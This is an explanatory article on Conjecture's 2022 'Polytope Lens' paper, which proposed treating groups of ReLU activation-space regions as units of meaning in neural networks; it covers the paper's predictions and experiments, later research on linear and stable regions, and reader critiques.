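# Conjecture's "Polytope Lens" paper and the end of its interpretability research

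## Neurons, directions and polytopes as units of a neural network

The polytope lens is a proposed way to describe the inside of an artificial neural network. Its basic unit is the polytope, a flat-sided region of the space of the network's possible internal states. Within each region, the network only multiplies by one fixed matrix and adds one fixed vector. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) argued that groups of these regions might explain networks better than neurons and combinations of neurons, the units researchers had used until then. Sid Black and Lee Sharkey were equal first authors, with nine co-authors. They posted the work on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two linked discussion sites for AI safety research, on 23 September 2022, and a paper version on the preprint server arXiv on 22 November.

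The work came out of Conjecture, a start-up for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded the company, and most of its early staff came from EleutherAI, a volunteer group that had trained openly available language models. According to Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022), it began in March 2022 with the three founders and five employees. It announced itself on 8 April as a for-profit, venture-backed company in London (Conjecture, 2022). Its first research agenda included "scalable mechanistic interpretability", which it later dropped.

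### The search for a basic unit

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network computes by studying its weights and internal activity. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) defines a neuron as a single unit that takes inputs from other units and outputs one number. That number is the neuron's activation. A layer of 800 neurons therefore produces 800 activations for a given input, which can be treated as a single point, or vector, in an 800-dimensional activation space. The activations are unlabelled, so researchers have to decide which parts of this space to treat as units. A good choice lets them understand each part separately and then combine the explanations.

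The neuron is the obvious first candidate for the unit, and neuroscience had relied on it for about a century. Physiologists found cells in the frog's retina that detect small moving patches, and cells in the visual cortex that detect edges. Many neurons in artificial networks also seemed to respond to one recognisable thing. An activation function such as ReLU, which passes positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero, acts on each neuron separately, and this may encourage independent features to line up with individual neurons.

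Individual neurons often do not correspond to single concepts. Researchers usually check this by collecting the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and looking for what they have in common. For neuron 233 in a late layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier that interpretability researchers have long studied, the strongest examples were a mixture of dog noses and metal poles, and maybe boats. Black and colleagues show a similar case in the language model GPT2-Medium, where one neuron reacts to commas in lists, belittling adjectives such as "lame", and some prepositions. Such neurons are called polysemantic because they respond to several unrelated things, while a monosemantic unit responds to only one. Someone who sees only that the InceptionV1 neuron fired cannot tell whether the image contains a dog or a pole.

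Researchers therefore turned from single neurons to directions, which are linear combinations of neurons, such as 0.6 times one activation plus 0.8 times another. Standard methods for compressing data often find directions that track a single feature even where no single neuron does. On the features-as-directions view, the direction of an activation vector encodes what the network represents, and the vector's length encodes how strongly. By 2022, this view had successes to support it. Researchers had understood some circuits in InceptionV1 well enough to rebuild its curve detectors by hand and put them back into the network with little loss of performance.

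### Two complaints against directions

Black and colleagues accepted those successes and still thought directions incomplete, because of what nonlinear activation functions do to them.

One complaint concerns superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions. A layer with *n* neurons can have at most *n* directions at right angles to each other. If the network stores more features than that, some of their directions won't be at right angles and will interfere with each other. For example, if two feature directions are 60 degrees apart, activity of strength 1 along one registers as 0.5 along the other. A reading of 0.5 could then mean a weak instance of one feature or a strong instance of the other. Some directions will therefore be polysemantic, which is the same problem that neurons have.

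A ReLU network can remove some of this interference, which a purely linear network cannot do. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic had argued in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that the ReLU threshold removes interference when it is small enough. Black and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another that responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. Suppose a later "car" neuron adds the two activations and subtracts 1.5. If only one of the two neurons is active at strength 1, the result is −0.5 and ReLU returns zero. If both are active at strength 1, the result is 0.5 and the car neuron fires. The ambiguity is harmless here only because of the threshold, so an account that lists directions and leaves out thresholds doesn't explain how the network handles interference. This is evidence against what Black and colleagues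 call the naive version of the features-as-directions view, but not against a version that describes the directions before and after each nonlinearity and then explains the step between them.

The other complaint is that doubling an activation vector in a nonlinear network may change what it represents, not just the intensity. Larger activations can push some later neurons above their thresholds and others below, so the activations in later layers change direction even though the scaled vector does not. When Black and colleagues scaled up the hidden activations produced by a picture of a cougar, InceptionV1 began to classify it as a cheetah. They noted that a cheetah is still a big cat, and that such changes quite often lead to related categories. Even so, if a direction keeps its meaning only over some range of lengths, that range has to be specified, and the features-as-directions view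 does not specify it.

### How ReLU neurons cut up a space

The regions in the polytope lens come directly from the thresholds. Start with one ReLU neuron that receives an input vector **x**. It has a weight vector **w** and a constant *b*, its bias, and it computes

ReLU(**w**·**x** + *b*) = max(0, **w**·**x** + *b*).

The points where **w**·**x** + *b* equals zero form a flat surface called a hyperplane, which is a line when the input has two dimensions and a plane when it has three. The weights set its tilt, and the bias sets its distance from the origin. The neuron is on and passes its value along on one side of the hyperplane, but on the other side it is off, and the layer behaves as if that neuron's weights and bias were zero.

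Each neuron in a layer of *N* neurons contributes one cut. Together the cuts divide the input space into regions called polytopes, and the same neurons are on throughout each polytope. Some polytopes are closed shapes and others extend to infinity. There can be at most 2 to the power *N* of them, since each neuron is either on or off, but geometry often allows fewer. For example, three lines divide a plane into at most seven pieces, not eight. The diagonal matrix **D** has a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. **D** is constant within a polytope, so the layer's output there, **D**(**Wx** + **b**), is an affine transformation of the input, meaning a multiplication by a matrix followed by the addition of a constant vector.

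A second layer also makes cuts, but in the output of the first. In the original input space, each new cut is straight within any one first-layer polytope, because the first layer is affine there. The cut bends where it crosses a first-layer boundary, because the affine map changes. Every resulting piece still has a single affine map from input to output, since composing two affine maps gives another affine map.

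The construction can start at any layer, which is its main attraction for interpretability. The neurons in layers *L* to *L*+*K* divide the activation space at the input to layer *L* into polytopes. Each polytope has a spline code, a list of ones and zeros that records which of those neurons are on. The code identifies the polytope and shows the path that activity takes through the later layers. Including more layers gives longer codes and a finer division, so "the polytopes of layer *L*" has a definite meaning only once the later layers are specified. The input to the InceptionV1 layer that contains neuron 233 has 832 × 7 × 7 = 40,768 dimensions, so Black and colleagues could picture its polytopes only on a two-dimensional slice through the activations for a banana, a coffee cup and a projector.

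There is a compact way to write all this, which the authors took from earlier work on splines, functions made by joining simple pieces. A max-affine spline is the largest of several affine functions:

*z*(**x**) = max over *r* = 1, …, *R* of (**a**ᵣ·**x** + *b*ᵣ).

The pieces themselves determine the regions, because the piece with the largest value at **x** applies there. A ReLU neuron is the case *R* = 2. Its "off" piece has **a**₁ = **0** and *b*₁ = 0, and its "on" piece has the neuron's own weights and bias. A ReLU layer is a stack of such functions, one for each neuron.

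### A network with two hidden neurons

A very small example shows both what a polytope guarantees and what it does not. Let a network take two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and compute

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

It then gives class A the score h₁ and class B the score 1.5h₂, and predicts the class with the higher score. The two neurons divide the input space into four regions along the lines x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ = x₂. The first digit of the spline code refers to h₁ and the second to h₂.

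| Code | Region | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 0 |
| 01 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ > x₂ | 0 | 1.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ |
| 11 | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ > x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ |

The input (0.4, 0.2) lies in region 01. Score A is 0, score B is 0.3, and the network predicts B. Multiplying the input by a growing number *t* moves it straight away from the origin, to (0.4*t*, 0.2*t*). Neuron h₂ stays on throughout. Neuron h₁ switches on when 0.6*t* exceeds 1, at *t* = 5/3, which changes the code from 01 to 11.

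Up to that point the hidden vector (h₁, h₂) was (0, 0.2t), which grows without changing direction. Afterwards it is (0.6t − 1, 0.2t), which changes direction as it grows. Scaling in one layer has therefore changed the direction in the next, as Black and colleagues complained. The predicted class does not change at this boundary. At t = 3, score B is still higher than score A, at 0.9 against 0.8. The scores are equal when 0.6t − 1 = 0.3t, at t = 10/3, and A is higher after that. No neuron switches at t = 10/3, so the predicted class changes inside polytope 11, well past the boundary.

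The bias makes this possible. Inside region 11 the scores are **Mx** + **c**, where **c** is the constant vector (−1, 0). Multiplying **x** by *t* multiplies **Mx** by *t* but leaves **c** unchanged, so the −1 in class A's score matters less as the input grows. Without the −1, the scores for this input would be 0.6t and 0.3t, and A would win at every positive *t*. More generally, in a ReLU network with no biases, every boundary passes through the origin, the regions are cones, and scaling an input up or down never moves it out of its region or changes the prediction. If the −1 is kept and both ReLUs are deleted, the prediction still flips from B to A at t = 10/3, so the nonlinearity plays no part in the flip in this network.

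Black and colleagues expected to find interpretable directions within each polytope that are "scale invariant". This is true of steps, since adding a fixed vector **v** changes the scores by **Mv** from any starting point, as long as the step stays inside the polytope. It is not true in general of rescaling a whole activation vector, because the map is affine and not strictly linear. They also contrasted real networks with a "fully linear" one, in which scaling leaves the predicted class the same, but that contrast holds only if the linear network has no biases. The two-neuron example shows that scaling can change the class without crossing a polytope boundary, but not how often this happens in InceptionV1. A change of class in the paper's scaling experiments, which only partly supported its prediction, is therefore not proof that a boundary is nearby.

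### Smooth activation functions

The description so far depends on ReLU's sharp corner at zero. Many networks, including GPT-2, use smooth activation functions such as GELU, which roughly follow ReLU's shape but round off the corner. With these functions, there is no exact point at which a neuron switches on, so there are no exact polytopes.

*From Hard to Soft* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018) had replaced the ones and zeros of the code with probabilities. If *u* is the value **w**·**x** + *b* that reaches the activation function, the probability that the neuron is in its "on" region is given by the sigmoid function, *p* = eᵘ/(1 + eᵘ). The output is the average of the two affine pieces, weighted by their probabilities, which is (1 − *p*) × 0 + *p* × *u* = *pu*. This is the sigmoid gated linear unit, a known smooth activation function. Adding a parameter that sets how sharply *p* rises from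 0 to 1 gives the function called swish, which approaches ReLU as the rise becomes vertical.

In the small network above, the input (0.4, 0.2) gives *u* = −0.4 for h₁ and *u* = 0.2 for h₂, so the code 01 becomes roughly (0.40, 0.55). Both neurons are now about half on, and the network blends all the affine pieces instead of choosing one. Far from a boundary, it still comes close to choosing one, since at *u* = 5 the probability that a neuron is on is above 0.99. Black and colleagues did not add to this treatment but cited Balestriero and Baraniuk's work as covering GELU too, which is reasonable because GELU is very close to swish with a particular sharpness. However, each region no longer has exactly one affine map, which makes the polytope description somewhat less appealing. Black and colleagues also left open how to handle attention, which language models use to combine information from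 different positions in a text, because attention multiplies activations together.

### What was old and what was new

Most of the geometry came from earlier work, as Black and colleagues acknowledged. They traced it to *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Nair and Hinton, 2010), which noted that each rectified unit corresponds to a hyperplane and that *N* units can create 2 to the power *N* regions, each with its own linear model. This observation was secondary to Nair and Hinton's main aim, which was to develop units that learn better features for recognising objects and faces. Later theorists counted the regions. In 2015 Rupesh Srivastava and colleagues clustered the on-off codes in the final layer of a small network that read handwritten digits, so using codes to interpret a network also had a precedent.

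The spline formulation comes from Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*. They proved that a large class of networks, including standard convolutional ones, are compositions of max-affine spline operators, and that for a fixed input, the output is an affine transformation of that input. They also measured the distance between two images by the difference between their region codes, reasoning that a network treats two signals as similar if they fall in the same region. This is already close to the idea that inputs with similar codes might have similar meanings. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019), which they wrote with two more co-authors, describes the shapes of the regions. Work on the mathematics has continued independently of Conjecture. *SplineCam* (2023) gives a method for drawing the regions exactly, and *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial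 Robustness* (2026) still writes ReLU as a max-affine spline with two pieces.

The Polytope Lens paper also does not cite *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018), in which Chu, Hu and colleagues had used the same polytopes to interpret networks four years earlier. They proved that every region is convex. When the on-off state of every neuron is fixed, the value that reaches each neuron is an affine function of the input, so requiring a neuron to be in its given state imposes a linear inequality. The region is the set of points that satisfy all these inequalities, and such a set is always convex. Their method, OpenBox, computes the affine map for each region that contains data and uses it to identify which pixels carry the most weight. In a network that distinguished ankle boots from bags, the weights highlighted the ankle and heel of the boot. Chu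 and colleagues also found that networks use far fewer regions than they could. A network with 22 hidden neurons had about 4.2 million possible on-off patterns, but they counted only 266.

Black and colleagues wrote that the polytope view had gone largely unnoticed in the wider interpretability field, especially in work on language models. That seems fair for language models, but Chu and colleagues are an exception in interpretability more generally. They explained the polytopes of tiny networks one at a time, in terms of the input pixels. Their method does not carry over to a hidden layer of InceptionV1, which has too many polytopes to examine individually.

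In 2022, Black and colleagues took the new step of grouping polytopes. Two polytopes that share a boundary have codes that differ in a single place, because crossing the boundary switches one neuron. In a network of many thousands of neurons this is a small change, so the affine maps on the two sides will be similar unless that neuron has unusually large weights. The number of places in which two codes differ therefore roughly measures how differently the network treats two activation vectors. From this Black and colleagues drew their central claim that the unit of meaning in a network, which one might call a feature, is a group of nearby polytopes that implement similar transformations.

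They presented this as an amendment to the features-as-directions view, not a replacement for it. Vectors in nearby polytopes usually point in similar directions, so the two accounts will often agree, but polytopes add a limit on how far a direction can be trusted. However, the step from similar transformation to similar meaning is a conjecture about what training does, and no theorem about splines supports it. Even an untrained network with random weights has polytopes, and neighbouring ones have similar affine maps. The authors also conceded that polytopes are much harder to reason about than directions, and would have to give greater predictive power to justify the extra difficulty.

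## The paper's three predictions and how they were tested

### From a shared boundary to a shared meaning

The claim that a group of nearby polytopes carries a single meaning depends on two other claims, that neighbouring polytopes have similar affine transformations and that similar transformations have similar meanings.

The first step can fail if the neuron that switches at the boundary has unusually large weights. If its incoming weights are **w**, its bias is *b* and its outgoing weights are **u**, switching it on adds **u**(**w**·**x** + *b*) to the next layer's input. This term is zero at the boundary, so the input changes continuously. At a distance *d* past the boundary, the term's length is *d* times the product of the lengths of **w** and **u**. With large enough weights, two neighbouring polytopes can compute very different functions, as Sharkey acknowledged when a reader asked.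 Comparing spline codes doesn't reveal this, because each switched neuron counts as one difference, whatever its weights.

The second step is looser, because two activations in the same polytope go through the same affine map but can start far apart and end up far apart. In the two-neuron network described earlier, the predicted class changed inside a single polytope. Conversely, two photographs of cats may lie in distant polytopes of the input space and come together only in later layers, which Black and colleagues call representational convergence. Nearby polytopes are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a shared meaning, and only experiments can show how often the two occur together in trained networks.

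### Prediction 1: polysemantic directions cross several regions

If the argument is right, a neuron that responds to dog noses and metal poles should overlap with one region for noses and another for poles. Black and colleagues first looked for these regions by grouping activations from InceptionV1 and GPT2-small with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters of points. For InceptionV1, each point consisted of all the channels (the outputs of a layer's different filters) at one fixed position in an image. For GPT2-small, each point consisted of all 3,072 activations in the hidden layer of an MLP, the block of ordinary neurons in each layer of a language model. According to Sharkey, they sampled six evenly spaced tokens, or word pieces, from each 1,024-token sequence, leaving out the first 100.

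Most of the clusters looked monosemantic. Some in InceptionV1 contained one type of animal, and some in the later layers of GPT2-small contained DNA strings or a particular emotional state. Clustering the spline codes also worked. One early cluster grouped "http" with "https", while later ones collected decimal points or different terms for the patients in medical trials. The authors found this mildly surprising, since a code records which neurons are on but not how strongly. But the code also confines the activation to one polytope, so it keeps much of the information about the activation's magnitude.

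This is weaker evidence for polytopes than it first appears. The paper gives examples of monosemantic clusters but not the percentage of clusters that are monosemantic. The authors also expected any algorithm that groups sufficiently close points to produce such clusters, so the result may reflect only the closeness of the points. The prediction required the meanings of a polysemantic direction to correspond to monosemantic regions that have a nonzero inner product with that direction. If monosemantic regions exist, this prediction can hardly fail, because almost every region has a nonzero inner product with almost every direction.

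A commenter on LessWrong raised a related doubt. After Sharkey told them that the authors had clustered whole activation vectors, not projections onto a single direction, the commenter distinguished two claims. The first was that a network gives similar inputs similar activations, which the commenter found fairly intuitive. The second was that projections onto one polysemantic direction fall into clusters that each have a clear meaning, which would be surprising and strong evidence for polytopes. The commenter thought the authors had shown only the first, and that seems right. In another exchange, Sharkey added that a cluster has one meaning only at one level of abstraction and may combine several simpler features.

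The paper came closest to testing the second claim in an experiment on GPT2-small. The authors used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates activations as sums of a few non-negative directions, to extract 64 directions from layer 4. They then plotted how closely each activation aligned with each direction and coloured the activations by spline-code cluster. On a strong version of the polytope lens, these directions might change their meaning at different lengths. Most of them instead appeared monosemantic, with one meaning each, and the authors found such directions in InceptionV1 too. They concluded that some directions keep their meaning across all the polytopes of a layer.

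The plots do not rule out the strong version. They measured alignment by cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length, so they could not show a meaning that changes with length. They also displayed only the best-aligned activations. Still, the experiment fits poorly with the paper's abstract, which says that polytopes can identify monosemantic regions while "directions are not in general monosemantic". That is true of individual neurons and random directions, but the abstract does not mention that well-chosen directions also mostly had one meaning.

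### Prediction 2: boundaries fall between meanings

The second prediction was that polytope boundaries are denser between inputs with different meanings than between inputs with similar meanings. One reason to expect this is that thresholds stop overlapping features from activating each other, so boundaries should lie between those features' directions. Another is that a classifier has to separate classes that no flat surface separates in the original data. Affine maps alone cannot do this, but a ReLU neuron can help by folding the data along its boundary.

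Black and colleagues tested this prediction on InceptionV1 with a measure called polytope density, the number of places where two activation vectors' spline codes differ, divided by the distance between the vectors. Without the division, pairs from different classes would show more boundaries simply because they lie further apart. Density was lower between images of the same class than between images of different classes (Welch's t-test, t = −14.7, p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the authors called it small. The difference grew in layers closer to the output. They expected this because two pictures of dogs may share few lines and curves but will both contain fur, a face and a tail.

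In an untrained network, same-class pairs did not have the lower density, which suggests that training produced the difference.

Geometry could still explain part of it. When many random hyperplanes pass through the origin, the number that separate two vectors of equal length is proportional to the angle between them, but the straight-line distance grows more slowly than the angle. Density is therefore about 6% higher for vectors 90 degrees apart than for vectors 60 degrees apart, although these hyperplanes have nothing to do with meaning. In a trained network, images of different classes tend to have more distant activations, which may raise their density in the same way. The untrained control doesn't rule this out, because an untrained network probably doesn't place images of the same class much closer together. Comparing pairs at equal distances would help settle this.

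The researchers also measured the density of polytope boundaries along paths from one image's activation to another's. In the layer inception3a, density was highest in the middle of the path, where the predicted class changed most often, but they described this trend as relatively weak. Averaged over 200 paths, the density curve flattened in later layers, so any extra boundaries there seem to be spread along the whole path.

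Later work on classifiers found a much larger effect. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) reports the number of linear regions, another name for polytopes, in two-dimensional slices of equal area late in training. Two slices around the decision boundary contained 88,362 and 123,156 regions, while two slices away from it contained 32,018 and 33,273. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) connects the drop late in training in the number of regions near data points with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Under certain assumptions about training, the strength of the penalty limits a measure of how densely region boundaries lie around the data. In experiments, networks with stronger weight decay typically scored lower on this measure. Prediction 2 therefore has better support for classifiers than it had in 2022, at least for boundaries between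 predicted classes.

### Prediction 3: boundaries mark where a direction stops being valid

Scaling an activation vector far enough changes the predicted class. The polytope lens predicts that this change tends to happen where the vector crosses densely packed polytope boundaries. To test this, Black and colleagues scaled activations from inception3a up and down and recorded the local boundary density and the score for each class.

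Boundary density peaked clearly about halfway between the original vector and the origin. However, many class changes also occurred when the vector was scaled up, in distant regions where boundaries were sparse. "Polytope Lens" concludes that dense boundaries mark only the inner limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning, and calls the prediction partially supported. It suggests that very large activations can move a long way even when the transformations applied to them are small.

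Even the inner limit is doubtful. The same peak appeared when random noise replaced an image's activation, so it cannot mark the valid range of a particular feature. A simpler possible explanation is that the peak's position reflects the usual size of the biases and has little to do with meaning. A neuron that takes the scaled vector *t***a** directly as input will switch when *t*(**w**·**a**) + *b* = 0, that is, at *t* = −*b*/(**w**·**a**). If **w**·**a** is typically about twice the size of the bias, many of the neurons that switch will do so near *t* = 1/2. Each switches at most once along the line, so few are left to switch far from the origin.

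The peak was absent in an untrained network, where the predicted class also never changed. The "Polytope Lens" paper attributes the constant class to activations that converged on the same output, but does not investigate why they did. Biases at or near zero would be enough to explain both results, since scaling never crosses a boundary in a network without biases. If the untrained network had such biases, its lack of a peak is little evidence of whether training places boundaries at the edge of a feature's valid range.

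### Larger regions in language models

Researchers who later studied regions in language models mostly changed the direction of activations, not their length. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) point out in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* that normalisation steps in these models keep activations close to the surface of a sphere. They took the residual stream (the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to) after the first layer, moved it step by step from its value for one prompt to its value for another, and measured how much the model's final activations changed.

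For dissimilar prompts, the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. Models with random weights had none, and in the OLMo and Qwen2 model families the jumps became sharper with training and model size. The regions are far larger than polytopes. A path typically crossed only one stable-region boundary, while hundreds or thousands of neurons in the last layer of the smallest model switched sign. This count underestimates the polytope boundaries crossed, since it covers a single layer and compares only the ends of the path.

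This fits the idea that meaning belongs to groups of polytopes, but it shows that most single boundaries make no visible difference to the output. Polytopes are also too fine-grained to interpret individually. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports 145,834 different on-off patterns among 220,738 samples, or about 1.5 samples per pattern, in the second layer of a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

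The evidence that stable regions correspond to meanings is weaker. Janiak and colleagues examined many pairs of prompts. Pairs whose output changed only gradually consistently ended in the same token, while pairs with sharp jumps ended in different ones. For example, the output changed gradually between two unrelated passages that both ended in "the". After only one layer, the regions may depend largely on the last word. They also tested only a handful of fairly small models, and noted that Gemma was an exception.

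The closest test of prediction 2 in a language model came in *Activation Plateaus* (2025), a post about the same flat stretches in GPT-2 Large. It reports spline codes along a path between two prompts, counting a neuron as on when its output was above zero. The number of switches per unit of distance rose at the jump in most layers, but not elsewhere on the path or for a pair of prompts without plateaus. Holding the MLP outputs fixed removed the plateaus completely, while holding the attention outputs fixed had little effect. The post illustrates the rise with example prompts and calls it medium-sized, so it supports prediction 2 but doesn't show how general the pattern is.

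The idea behind prediction 3, that a description should include where real activations lie, also has some support. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations built from such directions lack the plateaus found around real activations. Adding up plausible directions evidently misses something about real activations, though not necessarily a polytope boundary.

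### Regions and directions together

If directions also matter, the shape of a plateau should depend on them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in six language models, including a version of Gemma, in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They computed directions for concepts such as gender by averaging the differences between paired prompts (such as "He ran home" and "She ran home"). They then rotated an early activation towards one of these directions, or towards a mixture of two, until later activations changed by more than a set amount.

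If the model responded only to the overall size of the change, the turning points for different mixtures would trace an ellipse, a curve with exponent *p* = 2. The measured *p* was about 2.3 for concept directions and about 2 for random ones. For two equally sensitive directions, 2.3 means that an even mixture has to go about 5% further than either direction alone to reach its turning point, measured by the sine of the angle. The effect is small, but it suggests that the boundaries of a region are arranged around feature directions. This agrees with the factorisation result under prediction 1, where directions kept their meaning across polytopes.

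*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that directions of this kind are unavoidable. Parts of a transformer pass information through linear maps, and the paper presents a theorem that any feature decoded through such a map must occupy a linear subspace that stays the same across contexts. This would help explain why simple factorisation found so many monosemantic directions. But the theorem is about what a linear map can read out. It doesn't explain how the thresholds in an MLP compute new features from old ones, which was the reason for introducing polytopes.

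Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) used spline theory in *SplInterp* to show what each approach gives up. They pointed out that a sparse autoencoder has polytopes of its own, because it applies one affine map wherever the same dictionary directions are active. They proved that the most accurate piecewise affine autoencoder would give every region its own centre and set of directions. Its coordinates would then be hard to interpret, since the third coordinate in one region would be unrelated to the third in another. A sparse autoencoder avoids this by sharing directions between regions, but is less accurate as a result. In a small test with 100 points in three clusters, its error was lower than plain clustering's but higher than that of clustering with local directions. The regions in Black and colleagues' first experiment correspond to plain clustering, which they had noted amounts to a dictionary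 with only one element active at a time.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues used clustering with local directions in *From Directions to Regions* (2026). They modelled the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B as up to 32,000 overlapping Gaussian clouds, each with a centre and ten directions of variation. For 61% of the clouds they checked, at least one of the three nearest neighbours had the same theme. They rated 96% of their decomposition as interpretable, weighted by size of contribution, against 29% for sparse autoencoders, but they judged the two methods by different procedures. Moving activations towards a cloud's centre usually steered a model's output towards a concept better than adding a sparse autoencoder's direction did, but prompting the model worked better than both.

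They also found that the centres and the local directions carry different information. In Gemma, the centres alone were enough to locate facts such as which continent a place is in. On a multiple-choice task that depended on the position of the answer, accuracy fell from 80% to 39% without the local directions. This is good evidence that regions are units of meaning, the part of prediction 1 that the 2022 clustering had only illustrated. It does not support polytopes in particular, because Shafran and colleagues fitted their regions to the data instead of using the neurons' thresholds.

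Ma and Wolfinger (2026) return to exact linear regions in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*. They define a concept as a cell in the final layer's space, the region where one token gets the highest score. When they tried to separate words for animals from words for plants, the error rate in the model Phi-2 was 11.1% with cells and 12.1% with the best rival definition. In Gemma-2-2B, it was 10.8% with cells and 8.7% with the best rival. These gaps are no larger than the spread between runs, so neither definition is clearly better.

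Ma and Wolfinger then extend the labels to earlier layers. They replace smooth activation functions with piecewise linear approximations. They then label each linear region with the token that the remaining layers would predict from an activation in it, with attention to other tokens switched off. This comes close to assigning a meaning to each polytope. However, an affine map can give different predictions in different parts of a region, so a region may need more than one label. In the two-neuron network, region 11 would need both A and B.

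## How readers, Conjecture and the Omega critique judged the paper

Readers on LessWrong mostly accepted the geometry. One pointed out that every ReLU network manipulates polytopes, even a network with random weights. But readers doubted whether describing a network this way helps anyone understand it. Lee Sharkey replied to several of them.

### Layer normalisation

One commenter's main worry was layer normalisation, which transformers apply each time a layer reads from the residual stream. It subtracts the mean of the activations and divides by their standard deviation, so every vector ends up with about the same length. This rescaling would preserve a feature represented by a direction, but it could push an activation out of the group of polytopes that represents a feature. The amount of rescaling also depends on everything else the model is representing at the time, which makes it hard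 for the model to control. The commenter suggested that training would therefore strongly favour meaningful directions over meaningful polytopes.

The same commenter said that some GPT-2 models seem to have a very large component in one direction of the residual stream, which might let information about scale survive normalisation. If that component always has length 100, and the rest of the vector grows from length 5 to length 10, the total length rises by less than 0.4%. Normalisation divides by almost the same number each time, so the rest of the vector still roughly doubles.

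Sharkey called the objection reasonable and said the authors had not thought much about layer normalisation. Sharkey added that meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes can coexist, and that polytopes are essentially directions if every boundary passes through the origin. But each layer is still nonlinear, so an explanation probably has to deal with the nonlinearity somewhere.

A later post, *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic*, works through the objection for a single MLP layer. Layer normalisation sends a vector and any positive multiple of it to the same point on a sphere. The layer's neurons divide the sphere's surface into pieces, and a given direction always lands in the same piece, whatever the vector's original length. One direction therefore cannot pass through several of that layer's polytopes, contrary to the polytope lens's prediction.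 The post also warns that removing layer normalisation to make models easier to interpret could have the opposite effect.

The result is narrower than the post's title suggests. "Monosemantic" there means only that the layer applies the same affine transformation to every vector in that direction, which doesn't guarantee a single meaning that a person could recognise. A reader added that the result covers only activations made up of one direction. Real activations are sums of many directions, and the other directions can push the normalised vector into a different piece. The post's author agreed.

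The two-neuron network from earlier shows that normalisation removes the dependence on length, but that boundaries still matter when features combine. Suppose the network first rescales every input to length 1, without subtracting the mean, because that would remove nearly everything from an input of two numbers. The input (0.4, 0.2) becomes about (0.89, 0.45), which gives class A a score of 0.34 and class B 0.67. Multiplying the input by *t* now changes nothing, so the switch from B to A at *t* = 10/3 disappears. Adding a second component, (0, 0.2), turns the input into (0.4, 0.4), which switches h₂ off and gives A the higher score.

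This objection weakens the paper's argument about scaling more than its argument about interference. The scaling experiments used an image classifier, so the objection doesn't undermine their results, but it makes those results a poor guide to language models.

### Nonlinear steps between directions

The same commenter also thought that Black and colleagues had misdescribed the view they wanted to amend. Researchers who work with directions look for meaningful ones after each nonlinear step, rather than assuming that the whole network is linear, and then try to explain how that step turned the old directions into new ones. The commenter had done this for a network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A purely linear function could only mix the old directions, not create new meaningful ones, so the directions view depends on the nonlinearities as much as the polytope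 view does.

This objection succeeds against part of the paper's case. Black and colleagues argued that large networks far outperform equivalent linear ones, which suggests that they make serious use of their nonlinearities. That is true of how networks compute features, but the features themselves could still be directions.

The paper's better argument is that even a complete dictionary of a layer's feature directions may not show which later neurons will switch on. Each combination of active features produces its own pattern of interference, and that pattern determines which later neurons exceed their thresholds. A dictionary of 1,000 features, with ten active at a time, allows about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations. Black and colleagues argued that for most of them, it would be hard to predict which neurons switch on without calculating the interference. They accepted that the dictionary might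 be enough if interference is always negligible on realistic inputs.

The disagreement therefore depends on how much interference occurs in trained networks, which the paper did not measure. Polytopes do not solve the problem of combinations either. Someone has to run the network to obtain a spline code.

### Counting boundaries or measuring the function

Another commenter asked what polytopes add to the ordinary study of functions. Each layer's activations are a function of the network's input, and in a ReLU network each polytope is a region where that function is linear. To check whether a scaled activation has left the range where the later layers behave normally, one could measure how much the function's derivative changes along the way instead of counting boundaries. This also works for smooth activation functions such as tanh.

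Sharkey replied that Balestriero and Baraniuk had already extended splines to smooth functions. He also objected that the commenter had defined a feature by the inputs that bring some combination of neurons close to its maximum, which was the assumption the authors wanted to relax. He accepted that the scaling result is unsurprising from many perspectives, and said it should surprise only someone who treats features as directions and sets no limit on the range in which they hold.

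That answers the point about definitions, but the derivative seems the better measure. Inside a polytope the derivative is the matrix of the affine map, so it reflects the size of a switching neuron's weights, while polytope density does not. In the two-neuron network, switching h₁ on changes the matrix by about 1.4 and switching h₂ on changes it by about 2.1, but each adds one to the difference between the codes. Sharkey suggested to another reader much the same measure, the distance between the matrices on the two sides of a boundary.

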